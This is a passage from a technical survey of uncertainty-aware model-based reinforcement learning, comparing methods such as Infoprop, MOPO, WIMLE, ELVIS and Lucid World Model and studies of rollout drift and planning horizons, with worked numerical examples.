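Trajectory sampling adds extra randomness by switching between ensemble members. Infoprop, a later method from the same group, removes this randomness and uses the members' disagreement to decide when to stop a rollout. In the push example, one step works as follows.

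1. **Estimate the environment's distribution.** Infoprop fuses the five predictions into one bell curve with variance $\bar\Sigma$ and mean $\bar\mu$:
$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2} .$$
Here $\bar\mu = 1.0$ cm and $\bar\Sigma = 0.04$ cm². The fused variance is no smaller than each member's own, because the members all describe the same noise and do not provide independent measurements.
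2. **Measure the epistemic variance.** This is the spread of the members' means around $\bar\mu$, $\Sigma^\Delta = 0.02$ cm².
3. **Draw a sample as in trajectory sampling.** Suppose the second network, with a mean of 1.2 cm, produces 1.3 cm.
4. **Treat the sample as a noisy message.** Infoprop interprets 1.3 cm as the true next state plus channel noise of variance $\Sigma^\Delta$, like a signal received over a poor telephone line.
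5. **Infer the likely true state.** This takes a Kalman update like the one in the VRKN. The gain is $0.04/(0.04+0.02) = 2/3$, so the estimate is $1.0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.3 = 1.2$ cm, with a remaining variance of $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.04 = 0.013$ cm². The rollout continues from a random draw from this distribution.
6. **Add up the information lost.** The entropy of the distribution in step 5 measures how uncertain the true state remains once the sample is known. Infoprop adds it to a running total and stops the rollout if either the single step or the total exceeds its threshold.

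Over many samples, the states from step 5 have a variance of 0.04 cm², which matches the estimated noise of the environment. Trajectory sampling gives 0.06 cm². After ten identical pushes, the variance of the block's position is 0.4 cm² with Infoprop and 0.6 cm² with trajectory sampling. Drawing directly from the fused bell curve would give the same distribution of states, so sending a noisy message is mainly useful for measuring the loss.

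With positions rounded to a tenth of a millimetre, the entropy in the example is 5.6 bits. If the epistemic variance were a hundredth as large, the entropy would be 2.5 bits. If the ensemble members agreed perfectly, the sample would determine the state and no information would be lost.

After each retraining, the algorithm computes the one-step loss for every recorded transition. It sets the limit for a single step at the 99th percentile of these losses and the limit for the total at 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can last 100 steps if every step is about as certain as the most certain 1% of the data, and about 20 steps if the loss at each step is five times as high. Both limits apply separately to every state variable, and the rollout ends when any variable exceeds either limit.

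### Longer rollouts and an unstable critic

Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper for 120,000 steps and compared the three methods' rollouts from recorded states. MBPO's rollouts lasted 11 steps and spread widely. MACURA's stopped at 10 steps or earlier and stayed closer to the real data. Infoprop's lasted up to 100 steps and still followed the real distribution closely. When all three ran for up to 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts also drifted away from the real data, because MACURA checks each step separately and does not track the accumulated error.

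Infoprop performed at least as well as MACURA on four simulated robots and much better than MBPO, and its average rollouts were longer on every robot except Ant. On Humanoid, its performance became unstable towards the end of training. The imagined data still matched the real data then, but the critic's loss peaked whenever performance dropped. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore attribute the instability to overfitting in the critic and to the critic gradually losing its ability to learn.

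A test on Hopper supports this. The strictest limit on single steps, the 97th percentile, gave the best data but unstable learning, while a much looser limit, the 99.99th, gave steadier learning. With layer normalisation in the policy and critic networks, even the strictest limit gave stable learning. More accurate rollouts therefore did not automatically produce a better policy, which agrees with the MACURA results at small $\xi$.

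### What Infoprop assumes

In the region where it uses the model, Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias and that the members do not underestimate the environment's randomness.

If the block really moves 1.5 cm per push on average, all five networks predict too little movement. After ten pushes, the Infoprop rollout is centred 5 cm short of the true position, with a standard deviation of only 0.63 cm. Trajectory sampling has the same bias and a slightly wider spread (0.77 cm). Infoprop computes information loss only from the networks' disagreement and predicted noise, so the information loss does not reflect this shared error.

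If the networks are right on average but predict a variance of 0.01 cm² when the true value is 0.04, Infoprop generates pushes with a variance of 0.01, where trajectory sampling would give 0.03. Removing the disagreement therefore makes the data even less realistic. The remaining variance in step 5 also falls by about half, from 0.013 to 0.007. This lowers the measured loss, so the rollout can run longer even though the model is worse.

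A model may overestimate the environment's randomness, as RSSMs may do under filtering. This doesn't violate Infoprop's assumptions, but Infoprop would leave the excess noise in the rollout.

### Penalties when no new data will come

If the robot can still try things, it will sooner or later test a mistaken belief about the rim. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, and nothing corrects the model's mistakes before deployment. Offline methods therefore often build pessimism into the imagined rewards. MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts an uncertainty penalty:

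$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a) .$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ an estimate of the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for a push along the rim and 0.6 for a push on the stem, a penalty of 0.5 on the rim push reverses the ranking.

The simulation lemma shows when such a penalty is safe. If rewards are between 0 and 1, misplacing a share $q$ of the probability at one step changes the predicted return by at most $\gamma q/(1-\gamma)$. If the penalty is at least that large for every state and action, no policy's penalised return in the model can exceed its real return, so exploiting the model no longer helps. But for $q = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the required penalty is 4.95 per step, about five times the largest reward. A penalty small enough to be useful in such a case loses the strict guarantee.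 The guarantee also fails wherever $u$ misses an error, which can happen when the ensemble members are all wrong in the same way.

Pessimism makes the agent avoid good options it has no data on. If the rim would guide the block to its goal, an agent trained with the penalty will not discover this. This matters more for an agent that is still learning online. M2AC, an earlier method that adapts rollout length to uncertainty, also penalises uncertain rewards, and Frauenknecht and colleagues warn that this can keep the agent from extending the region where its model is accurate. Offline agents don't always need a penalty, since Ni and colleagues manage long horizons without one.

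### Weighting imagined transitions

*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) keeps every imagined transition but gives uncertain ones less weight when training the critic. It trains seven world models, each of which takes a random vector as an extra input, so different vectors can lead to different outcomes.

In training, a model generates an outcome for each of four random vectors and adjusts only the outcome closest to the recorded one. If the recording shows a ball falling to the left of a ridge, the closest generated outcome moves further left while one on the right stays where it is, so the model doesn't average the two.

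For each imagined step, the uncertainty $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the outputs of all seven models and all random vectors, averaged over the state variables and the reward. The step's weight in the critic's loss is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma},$$

and real transitions have a weight of 1. In the example of the push, $\sigma$ is 0.24 in centimetres, which gives a weight of 0.80. In millimetres, $\sigma$ would be 2.4 and the weight 0.29, so the weights depend on how the states are scaled.

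Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that positive weights do not change the values that an unlimited critic would learn, and that weights proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ give the most precise estimates for a simple linear critic. Their weighting formula is only loosely based on the second result. The first result implies that a critic that sees pushes against the rim only in imagination will still learn the model's wrong value for them, just more slowly. Weighting therefore protects the agent only where the critic also trains on more reliable data.

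The measure combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A ball that is equally likely to land at $-1$ or $+1$ gives $\sigma = 1$ and a weight of one half, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Aghabozorgi and colleagues accept this because noisy targets make learning less precise, whatever the source of the noise.

WIMLE did well on simulated robots that had been hard for model-based methods. On a set of difficult dog and humanoid tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, it reached 0.80 after 500,000 steps, while the best competitor, a method without a world model, reached 0.60. After a million steps the scores were closer, at 0.90 and 0.86. WIMLE also solved 8 of the 14 HumanoidBench tasks, while the best competitor solved 5.

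The tests of the weighting itself were narrower, using five runs on a single humanoid running task. When every weight was 1, learning was slower and at first could be worse than with no model. With the weights, performance improved as the horizon rose from 1 to 6 steps and stayed high at 8. On another task, learning remained stable with horizons of up to 40 steps. Keeping the weights but replacing the models with ones that predict a single bell curve also lowered performance considerably. The researchers still chose the horizon separately for each task, and all the models used measured states, not images.

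### Discounting distant imagined returns

*ELVIS* applies a similar idea to planning from images. It uses a single RSSM, so it has no ensemble to show where the dynamics are uncertain. Instead, it trains several critics on the latent states and uses their estimates to decide how much of a 15-step rollout should count. The return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda_t)\,\bar V_{t+1} + \lambda_t\, G_{t+1}\big],$$

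where $\bar V$ is the average of the critics' estimates. (This $\lambda_t$ is unrelated to MOPO's penalty strength.) When $\lambda_t$ is near 1, the return relies on the rest of the rollout, and when it is near 0, on the critics' estimate of the next state. With a constant $\lambda_t$ of 0.95, a reward ten steps ahead keeps 60% of its usual weight, and with 0.5 only 0.1%.

ELVIS lowers $\lambda_t$ as $\bar V + \beta\sigma_V$ rises, where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. Because this score combines estimated value with uncertainty, a high-value state shortens the effective horizon even when the critics agree, while a low-value state on which they disagree may leave it long. The critics' disagreement reflects uncertainty about the value of a predicted state, not about whether the RSSM predicted the right state. ELVIS uses the same return to train its policy and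 rank its plans. Its planner keeps several groups of action sequences to avoid averaging incompatible plans.

ELVIS ranked first or second on all 14 simulated control tasks with camera images when compared with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another agent that plans in a latent space. It did substantially better with a horizon of 15 steps than with one of 5. Replacing the variable $\lambda_t$ with one that ignores the critics' estimates caused a large drop in performance, which is the most direct evidence that this part of the design helps.

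*ELVIS* also trained the agents in a simulation of spraying sand onto a surface, then moved them to a real robot without further training. Airborne dust hid parts of the surface from the camera. Over five trials per method, the surface roughness was 2.2 mm with ELVIS, 9.3 mm with DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm with TD-MPC2. These agents differ in much more than their treatment of uncertainty, so the result does not show how much of the gain comes from the critics. *ELVIS* acknowledges that its tests cover only tasks with frequent rewards and that long rollouts at every decision add computation.

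### What each method gives up

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat an imagined push against a rim that the robot has never touched. The table covers the case where the networks disagree about that push.

| Method | Treatment of the imagined push | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO | The policy learns from it as from any other push | An ensemble, with one member used per step |
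| MACURA | The rollout ends and the push is discarded | All members at every step |
| Infoprop | The rollout ends once the loss is too large | All members at every step, and a check of all recorded data after each retraining |
| MOPO | The push stays, with a lower reward | An uncertainty estimate at every step |
| WIMLE | The push stays, with a lower weight | Seven models with four random vectors each, or 28 predictions per step |
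| ELVIS | The push stays, and the critics' estimate may replace much of what follows | Several critics, and a search with 15-step rollouts for every action |

Ending a rollout when the model becomes uncertain can still leave the critic too optimistic about nearby states. MACURA discards the push against the rim, but the last push it keeps may leave the block right beside the rim. The critic then has to estimate the value of that position without data on what happens next, so its estimate may be too high. While the robot is still collecting data, a high estimate leads it to push the block to the rim, and the real outcome corrects the model. In offline training, the estimate stays uncorrected, whereas an uncertainty penalty discourages pushing the block to the rim from the start.

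Caution also limits exploration. MACURA and Infoprop add noise to the robot's real actions so that the new data extends the region where long rollouts are possible. ELVIS adds $\beta\sigma_V$ to its score partly for the same purpose. MOPO doesn't need to explore because its agent won't collect more data.

Weighting and variable $\lambda_t$ keep all rollouts the same length. ELVIS describes this as a practical advantage because rollouts of varying length can force the software to recompile. MACURA and Infoprop instead stop rollouts early, which avoids computing predictions that are too uncertain to trust.

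## Whether uncertainty estimates track error in latent rollouts

MACURA and Infoprop stop a rollout when ensemble members disagree, so they depend on disagreement rising as predictions get worse. Both work on measured states. In a latent rollout, disagreement at step 20 measures how uncertain the next step is from the latent state the model has imagined. A planner also needs to know whether that latent state still matches the real scene.

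Suppose a push drives the real block into the rim, where it stops. The model has no training data on the rim and predicts that the block ends up in the middle of the table. Five predictors will agree about the next push, because pushes in the middle are common in the training data, and all five may be right about a block in that position. Their agreement reflects only local uncertainty, which covers the next step, and not the trajectory-level error that has built up since the rollout began.

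### Fifty steps in Dreamer's model

Berger and colleagues tested whether local disagreement tracks trajectory-level error in an RSSM. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks (cart-pole swing-up and three robot running or hopping tasks), with five runs per task and a million environment steps per run. Models with Gaussian and categorical latents gave similar results.

They measured disagreement among five extra predictors with the same kind of divergence as MACURA. To measure error in physical terms, they also trained a decoder that turns a latent state into the positions of the robot's body. The test had four steps:

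1. Start from 1,000 random states per run and roll the model out for 50 steps under the trained policy.
2. Among the latent states in these rollouts, pick the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.
3. From each start, run ten new rollouts of 50 steps, in which the policy chooses every action from the predicted state.
4. Carry out the same actions in the simulator and compare the body positions.

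The position error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level, even as the predicted robot moved further from the real one. When real images corrected the latent state before every prediction, the error stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones, so the growing error came from chaining predictions, not from the decoder.

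Imagined rollouts also predicted systematically more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, whereas predictions from image-corrected states were accurate.

Berger and colleagues attribute these results to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull rollouts towards regions of the latent space with plenty of training data, whether or not the real robot goes there. If the real robot trips, the imagined one may recover and keep running. Disagreement then falls because running is common in the training data, and the predicted reward rises because a trained agent's recordings contain a lot of good running. They suspect the effect comes from how variational latent models are built, so a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it.

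RSSM training is one plausible reason for such drift. The prior learns to match posteriors computed from recordings, so all its training targets are latent states of real scenes. Given an unusual input, it may still output an ordinary latent state. By contrast, many models of measured states predict only the change from the current state, so an unusual state stays unusual. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a comparison of world models in simple simulated environments, suggests another mechanism. The errors of three of its four models grew little with the horizon, possibly because the models gradually lost information about the trajectory and fell back on general knowledge of the dynamics. A rollout that had lost information about its starting state would also end up looking typical.

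### How much the projection and the choice of starts explain

The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the error. Berger and colleagues plotted the latent states along the two directions in which they vary most. A latent state has at least 230 numbers, so a rollout that appears to join the main flow may still differ from it in directions the plot omits. They plotted only the best run per task, and they call the results "observations rather than definitive findings".

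Rollouts from Infoprop's ensemble, plotted for comparison, became unstable when they started from unfamiliar states. That ensemble predicted measured states in a different simulation of a running robot, so the environment could explain part of the difference.

Regression to the mean could also explain the fall in disagreement, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a state's excess disagreement above the average shrinks by 20% per step, about a tenth of it is left after ten steps, even without any pull towards familiar regions. Part of the excess may come from chance differences among the five predictors. Another part may be real but short-lived, since a trained policy also brings the real robot back from odd poses.

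Regression to the mean should raise disagreement for the familiar starts. It stayed flat, but the rise could be too small to see. Suppose disagreement is 1 in 90% of states and 11 in the rest, for an average of 2. The familiar starts would rise from 1 to 2 and the unfamiliar ones would fall from 11 to 2. On a graph that reaches 11, the first line would look flat and the second would appear to drop to meet it. The researchers could improve the test by using another criterion to choose unfamiliar starts, such as poses missing from the recordings, and by checking whether disagreement falls as fast when real images correct the latent state.

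In rollouts from familiar starts, error grew while disagreement stayed low, and regression to the mean does not explain this. The result is the study's strongest evidence that local disagreement can miss trajectory-level error. It concerns averages, though, so disagreement might still distinguish better rollouts from worse ones at the same step.

The reward result doesn't depend on the choice of starts either, because it covers all 1,000 random states per run. However, model exploitation could also explain it. The policy learned to maximise reward inside this same model, which would make the imagined rewards too high. Janner and colleagues saw the opposite with MBPO, whose models tended to underestimate returns, but MBPO's rollouts were much shorter and used measured states.

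Current methods still rely on uncertainty to indicate error. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use an uncertainty signal to exclude unreliable imagined rollouts from policy training, and their agent outperformed earlier ones on driving, control and game benchmarks. Such a filter can help by removing locally inaccurate transitions, even if it misses rollouts that have drifted.

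### The same question with frozen features

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested disagreement between predictors in DINO-WM on Push-T. DINO-WM outputs a single prediction, with no variance to warn of likely error, so they trained three predictors on bootstrap samples. They also trained a probe, a small network that reads the block's position from the frozen features, to measure errors in pixels. The image is 512 pixels wide, and the block's crossbar spans 120.

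Disagreement tracked position error fairly well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated). Disagreement and error both rise when the block moves more, but the correlation was still 0.41 after the researchers held the amount of movement fixed. In rollouts without new images, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Starting from three real frames instead of one made no difference.

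Disagreement rose roughly linearly over all 50 steps, and the error rose too. But when Khan and Šiljak pooled the predictions from all steps, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A planner that compares plans of equal length gains nothing from a signal that only tracks the step number. It needs to know which of two 15-step rollouts is worse, and within a single step the correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.19 to 0.28.

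They also changed the world after training. The predictors received three real frames before each one-step prediction, so their input could show the effects of a change. The table shows how much the error and the disagreement changed relative to the same rollout in the original world.

| Change | Position error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
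| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Unseen shove of 80 pixels | × 11.2 | × 1.00, then × 0.74 two steps later |
| Different lighting, same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in 2% of those on the slippery floor. Disagreement rose most after the lighting change, which did not affect the block. The 4% rise in error there comes from the probe misreading the new images. By contrast, the gap between each prediction and the image features observed afterward doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold at the shove. This gap responds to physical changes, but it can be measured only after the step has happened, so a planner cannot use it to rank plans in advance.

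### Why the predictors miss the slippery floor

The features contain evidence of the slippery floor, but the predictors did not use it. A simple classifier given the same three frames told slippery from normal rollouts with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. Substituting frames from a different scene raised it by 6 to 65%.

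The predictors had little need to track the block's motion during training. Because of a programming error in the original task, the contact between pusher and block had no friction in any recording. The block moved only while something pushed it, and the predictors received the pusher's velocity as an input, so the current frame and the action were almost enough to predict the next frame. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because its members would all ignore the same evidence. They expect training with several levels of friction to fix this case, but not similar failures involving other properties that are constant in the data. They recommend predictors that infer the dynamics from how objects have recently responded.

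The three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM, so they may disagree more than well-trained ones would. The test that removed motion gave the same result on the published model. All the results come from one task and one model.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that disagreement was a poor guide to physical error late in a rollout, but disagreement fell or stayed flat in the RSSM study and rose in the DINO-WM study. This may be because the studies compared different kinds of predictions. In the RSSM study, a single model generates every latent state and all five predictors start from it, so their differences never accumulate. In the DINO-WM study, the predictors feed their own predictions back. If each one continues its own rollout, as the separate error curves for the three members suggest, small differences add up from step to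 step, as they do for PETS particles that keep the same ensemble member. Disagreement could then rise even if every rollout drifted towards familiar scenes. Khan and Šiljak infer from the rising disagreement that there was no such drift, but they did not measure how far the predictions lay from the training data.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured drift in five predictors on frozen features, using a simulated running robot. The predicted states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, so frozen features alone don't prevent drift. The predicted outcomes of different actions were also too similar. Both results are part of the pattern that Berger and colleagues describe, but Vakalis's full pre-specified test did not confirm an attractor.

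The actions may matter as well. Berger and colleagues let a trained policy react to each predicted state, so the model usually received familiar combinations of state and action. The actions in the DINO-WM rollouts were fixed in advance and could stop fitting the predicted scene. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DreamerV3, which contains an RSSM, to run 48 rollouts of 40 steps with random actions for a walking robot. These rollouts left the region of visited states, so an RSSM does not pull every rollout back to it, at least when the actions are unusual.

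Vakalis also found that how well disagreement ranks errors depends on the actions. Its rank correlation with error was 0.678 under actions like those of a trained policy, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, under random ones. The random case is relevant to planning because planners like the cross-entropy method begin their search with random actions. Vakalis measured error as the distance between feature vectors, and Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranked feature errors much better than physical ones.

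Vakalis combined disagreement with a direct measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for the predictors on which it was developed, but slightly worse for two other kinds of latent model (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417).

### Doubt inside the transition

Wen and colleagues propose a different source of uncertainty in their Lucid World Model, which applies to models with categorical latents. Their model replaces the constant 1% of uniform probability in DreamerV3's predictions with a quantity called doubt, which the same network outputs for each transition. For a variable with $K$ classes, the network produces an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each class, with total $S$. The doubt and the predicted probabilities are

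$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K},$$

where $W$ is a constant, set to 2 for DreamerV3. With three classes and evidence of 6, 2 and 0, the doubt is 0.2 and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. This is what a Bayesian observer would predict after eight trials with those outcomes. DreamerV3's constant 1% corresponds to 198 trials for every transition, including those that never occurred.

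Ordinary training can't determine the total evidence, because different totals can give the same probabilities and therefore the same prediction loss. Evidence of about 12.7, 4.7 and 0.7 gives a doubt of only 0.1, for example, but smaller values can give the same probabilities with more doubt. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls all evidence towards zero. Evidence stays high on recorded transitions because the model has to predict them, and it should shrink elsewhere.

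The penalty favours the smallest total that still gives the right probabilities. For a single transition in isolation, the doubt then settles near $K$ times the smallest predicted probability, which is $3 \times 0.067 = 0.2$ in the example. If a two-class variable behaves like a fair coin, its doubt is 1 after ten recordings or ten million, so doubt is not purely epistemic. The problem is smaller for a variable with 32 classes. A ball that falls left or right may use only two of them, so the other probabilities, and with them the doubt, can approach zero. Because a network shares its weights across all transitions, this argument also does not show that doubt rises on unfamiliar inputs, which has to be tested by experiment.

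The method computes the trust carried to step $n$ of a rollout by multiplying the trust $\tau$ in each step so far, where $\tau = (1-u)/0.99$ and $u$ is the average doubt over all the latent variables. Suppose a rollout has a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 everywhere else. The carried trust falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and stays at 0.37 after the rollout returns to familiar states. This addresses the fall in disagreement that Berger and colleagues saw from unfamiliar starts. It cannot help when doubt never rises, as happened with disagreement in their rollouts from familiar starts.

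The agent learns from imagined returns, which it computes as ELVIS does, except that it weights the rest of the rollout by a constant $\lambda$ times the trust in the step. Low trust in a step therefore shifts weight to the critic's estimate. In the example above, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of the full eight-step return falls from 0.70 to 0.26.

### How well doubt tracks error

The most relevant test discards the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust and measures how much this lowers the average prediction error. Across all steps, discarding the latest ones worked just as well, so this test does not show that trust tracks more than the step number. Wen and colleagues therefore also ranked predictions against others at the same step. Over ten runs on four control tasks, discarding by trust reduced the error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% for single-step doubt, 3.6% for the entropy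 of the prediction and nothing for the step number. Trust therefore carries some information about individual rollouts, but not much. It also partly tracks the step number by design, since a constant doubt of 5% would reduce it to 0.54 after 15 steps in any rollout.

The other tests mostly measure whether doubt rises in unfamiliar situations. Replacing all actions in DreamerV3 rollouts with random ones raised doubt by 30 to 133% on four tasks, while disagreement among five transition networks changed by less than 10%. In a maze with a newly opened room, doubt separated views of the room from familiar views with scores of 0.77 to 0.96 on four world models. Disagreement scored 0.33 to 0.83, so in some models it tended to be lower for views of the new room than for familiar views.

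Uncertainty also rose in a room where only the wall paint had changed, much as disagreement rose under new lighting in Push-T. In the main demonstration, an agent turned away from a repainted dead end when its uncertainty stayed high, and it reached the goal in 190 steps. With the same weights but no response to uncertainty, it circled in the dead end and took 362 steps. Turning away helped because the paint impaired the policy and the goal lay elsewhere, but it would have been a mistake if the goal had been in the repainted room. This was only one pair of runs, but a 50-seed experiment in Crafter, a survival game, gave a consistent result. Choosing among imagined futures by how much they were trusted reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

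### Uncertainty that grows with the horizon

In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) pre-train a probabilistic ensemble on videos without recorded actions, where many futures are possible because the model isn't told what the agent will do. The ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an extra loss encourages the predicted variance to increase with the distance. After fine-tuning for control, the model significantly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

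This should help with a model whose uncertainty is as low at step 50 as at step 1. But a variance that grows with the horizon in every rollout can be right on average at each step without showing which rollouts have gone wrong, and better control after fine-tuning does not establish that it can identify them. Error also does not always grow with the horizon. In *SmallWorlds*, the error on a task with a spinning object fell later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest. A loss that always pushes the variance up would contradict the data in such a case.

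### The spread of samples from one model

A stochastic world model can produce several futures for the same plan, so measuring their spread doesn't require an ensemble. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses this spread to explore. Its model predicts latent states by flow matching. For each candidate plan, the planner draws ten samples and computes their variance, averaged over the latent dimensions. It then subtracts a multiple of this variance from the predicted distance to the goal, so plans with uncertain outcomes score better.

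Feng and colleagues treat the samples as an ensemble and justify the bonus as an approximation of the agent's expected information gain. Their derivation measures information about the random noise from which the model generates each sample. Plan2Explore's reward comes from a similar formula that measures information about the model's weights and subtracts the randomness that every plausible model predicts. With noise as the unknown, there is nothing to subtract, so the information gain equals the entire entropy of the prediction. The agent would therefore receive the same bonus for a ball dropped on the ridge after a thousand drops as after ten, although it would have nothing left to learn from it.

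As with rollouts from a single RSSM, the samples all come from one set of weights, so their spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty only.

Hidden objects complicate this classification. In one test, a robot had to find the fridge in a simulated kitchen that it had not seen in training. Training on more kitchens would not show the model where the fridge is in a new one, so this uncertainty is aleatoric for the model. The robot can still remove it by looking around, and the bonus rewards plans that include this. The table gives successful episodes, grouped by how much of the fridge the robot could see at the start.

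| Share of the fridge visible | Deterministic model | Stochastic model, no bonus | Stochastic model with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50 to 80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80 to 95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus seems to help when the fridge is hidden and may hurt slightly when it is in view. But with six episodes per group, a gap as large as 1 versus 5 successes would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Most of the improvement over the deterministic model came from predicting several futures, with or without the bonus. The bonus also can't distinguish a hidden fridge from an outcome that stays random no matter how carefully the robot looks.

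The spread of samples is better suited to deciding how far ahead to predict. The system in *Intercepting the Future* (2026), which plans how a robot arm should handle moving objects, stops a rollout when the variance among its samples exceeds the 90th percentile of the training data, or after ten steps. It therefore predicts further ahead during smooth motion than after a collision. This is a sensible use of aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model's single prediction is of little use after a chaotic collision. The rule would not stop a rollout whose samples agree on a wrong prediction, and catching those errors would require an ensemble of such models.

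## When planning in a learned model stops working

Without a reliable warning of bad predictions, an agent discovers them only when the task fails. Several research groups have therefore measured task success directly while varying the planning horizon, the distance to the goal, the model's accuracy and the way the planner scores its plans. They found that prediction error was only one cause of failure, since some planners failed even with a perfect simulator in place of the model.

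### The length of the lookahead

Planners do badly when they look too few or too many steps ahead. Researchers have called this the planning horizon dilemma since at least 2019. A short plan misses later rewards, while a long one relies on worse predictions and has to be chosen from many more possible action sequences.

*POMRL* (2022) builds on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that shows how the best horizon depends on the amount of data. It applies to environments with a finite list of states, where the model is simply the recorded frequency of each transition. The planner may use a smaller discount than the task does, which gives it a shorter effective horizon $h$ than the task's own $h_{\text{task}}$. With $m$ recorded samples of every state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1, the planner loses at most roughly

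$$(h_{\text{task}} - h) + c\,\frac{h^2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

in return. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and the second is the cost of trusting an imperfect model. If $c$ is treated as constant, the sum is smallest at $h = \sqrt{m}/(2c)$, so four times as much data doubles the best horizon until it reaches the task's own. The bound is a worst case and does not predict the best horizon for a neural network.

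*HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon of a CEM planner and kept the model's weights fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four tasks had returns 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The planner sampled the same number of action sequences at every horizon, so the test cannot show whether returns fell because predictions got worse or because the search covered less of the larger space of sequences. Both probably contributed, since PlaNet's planner did best at about 8 steps even with the true simulator.

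Planning success also depends on the number of steps over which a model trains on its own predictions. Terver and colleagues found that two steps gave the best planning in simulation and that more steps lowered success. On real robot video, the best number was six, the largest they tried. They attribute this to a trade-off in which training on longer rollouts raises the error on real inputs but makes the model amplify its own errors less. Reducing this amplification seems to matter more with real recordings, whose dynamics are more complex.

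### Goals beyond the end of the rollout

A planner that looks five steps ahead can still aim at a goal fifty steps away by choosing the rollout that ends closest to it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) varied the rollout length and the distance to the goal separately. They trained predictors on five frozen image and video encoders and tested them on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks.

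The main measure starts from a moment in an expert demonstration. The model predicts the outcomes of the expert's next five steps and of 100 random alternatives. Each rollout's score is how close it comes to the image the expert reached $L$ steps after that moment. The plannable range is the largest $L$ at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. This range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks took 16 to 53.

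A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same planning range. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five to ten steps for one encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, but training on twenty-step rollouts extended it no further. Of the changes tested, only rolling the model out far enough to reach the target extended the range beyond ten steps. When the rollout length matched the distance to the target, the model ranked expert actions reliably at 20 steps, the longest distance in that test.

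Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the model with the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. With a five-step rollout, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would have gained almost nothing at that distance. The problem is the score, because good actions don't always bring the scene closer to the target. To pull an object, for example, the arm may first have to move around it, and a five-step rollout can end before that detour leads to progress.

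In full episodes with a distant goal image, the planner with V-JEPA 2.1 had these success rates over 320 episodes:

| Observations | Five-step rollout | Thirty-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first image | 23% | 36% |
| A new image after every step | 30% | 52% |

The thirty-step planner used six times as much computation as the five-step planner, and it still reached 47% when given the same budget. The best result was 76%, from five-step rollouts aimed at subgoals five steps ahead, which the researchers took from an expert's run of the same episode. A robot that has to find its own way has no such run, so the 76% shows how much good subgoals can help rather than how well current systems perform.

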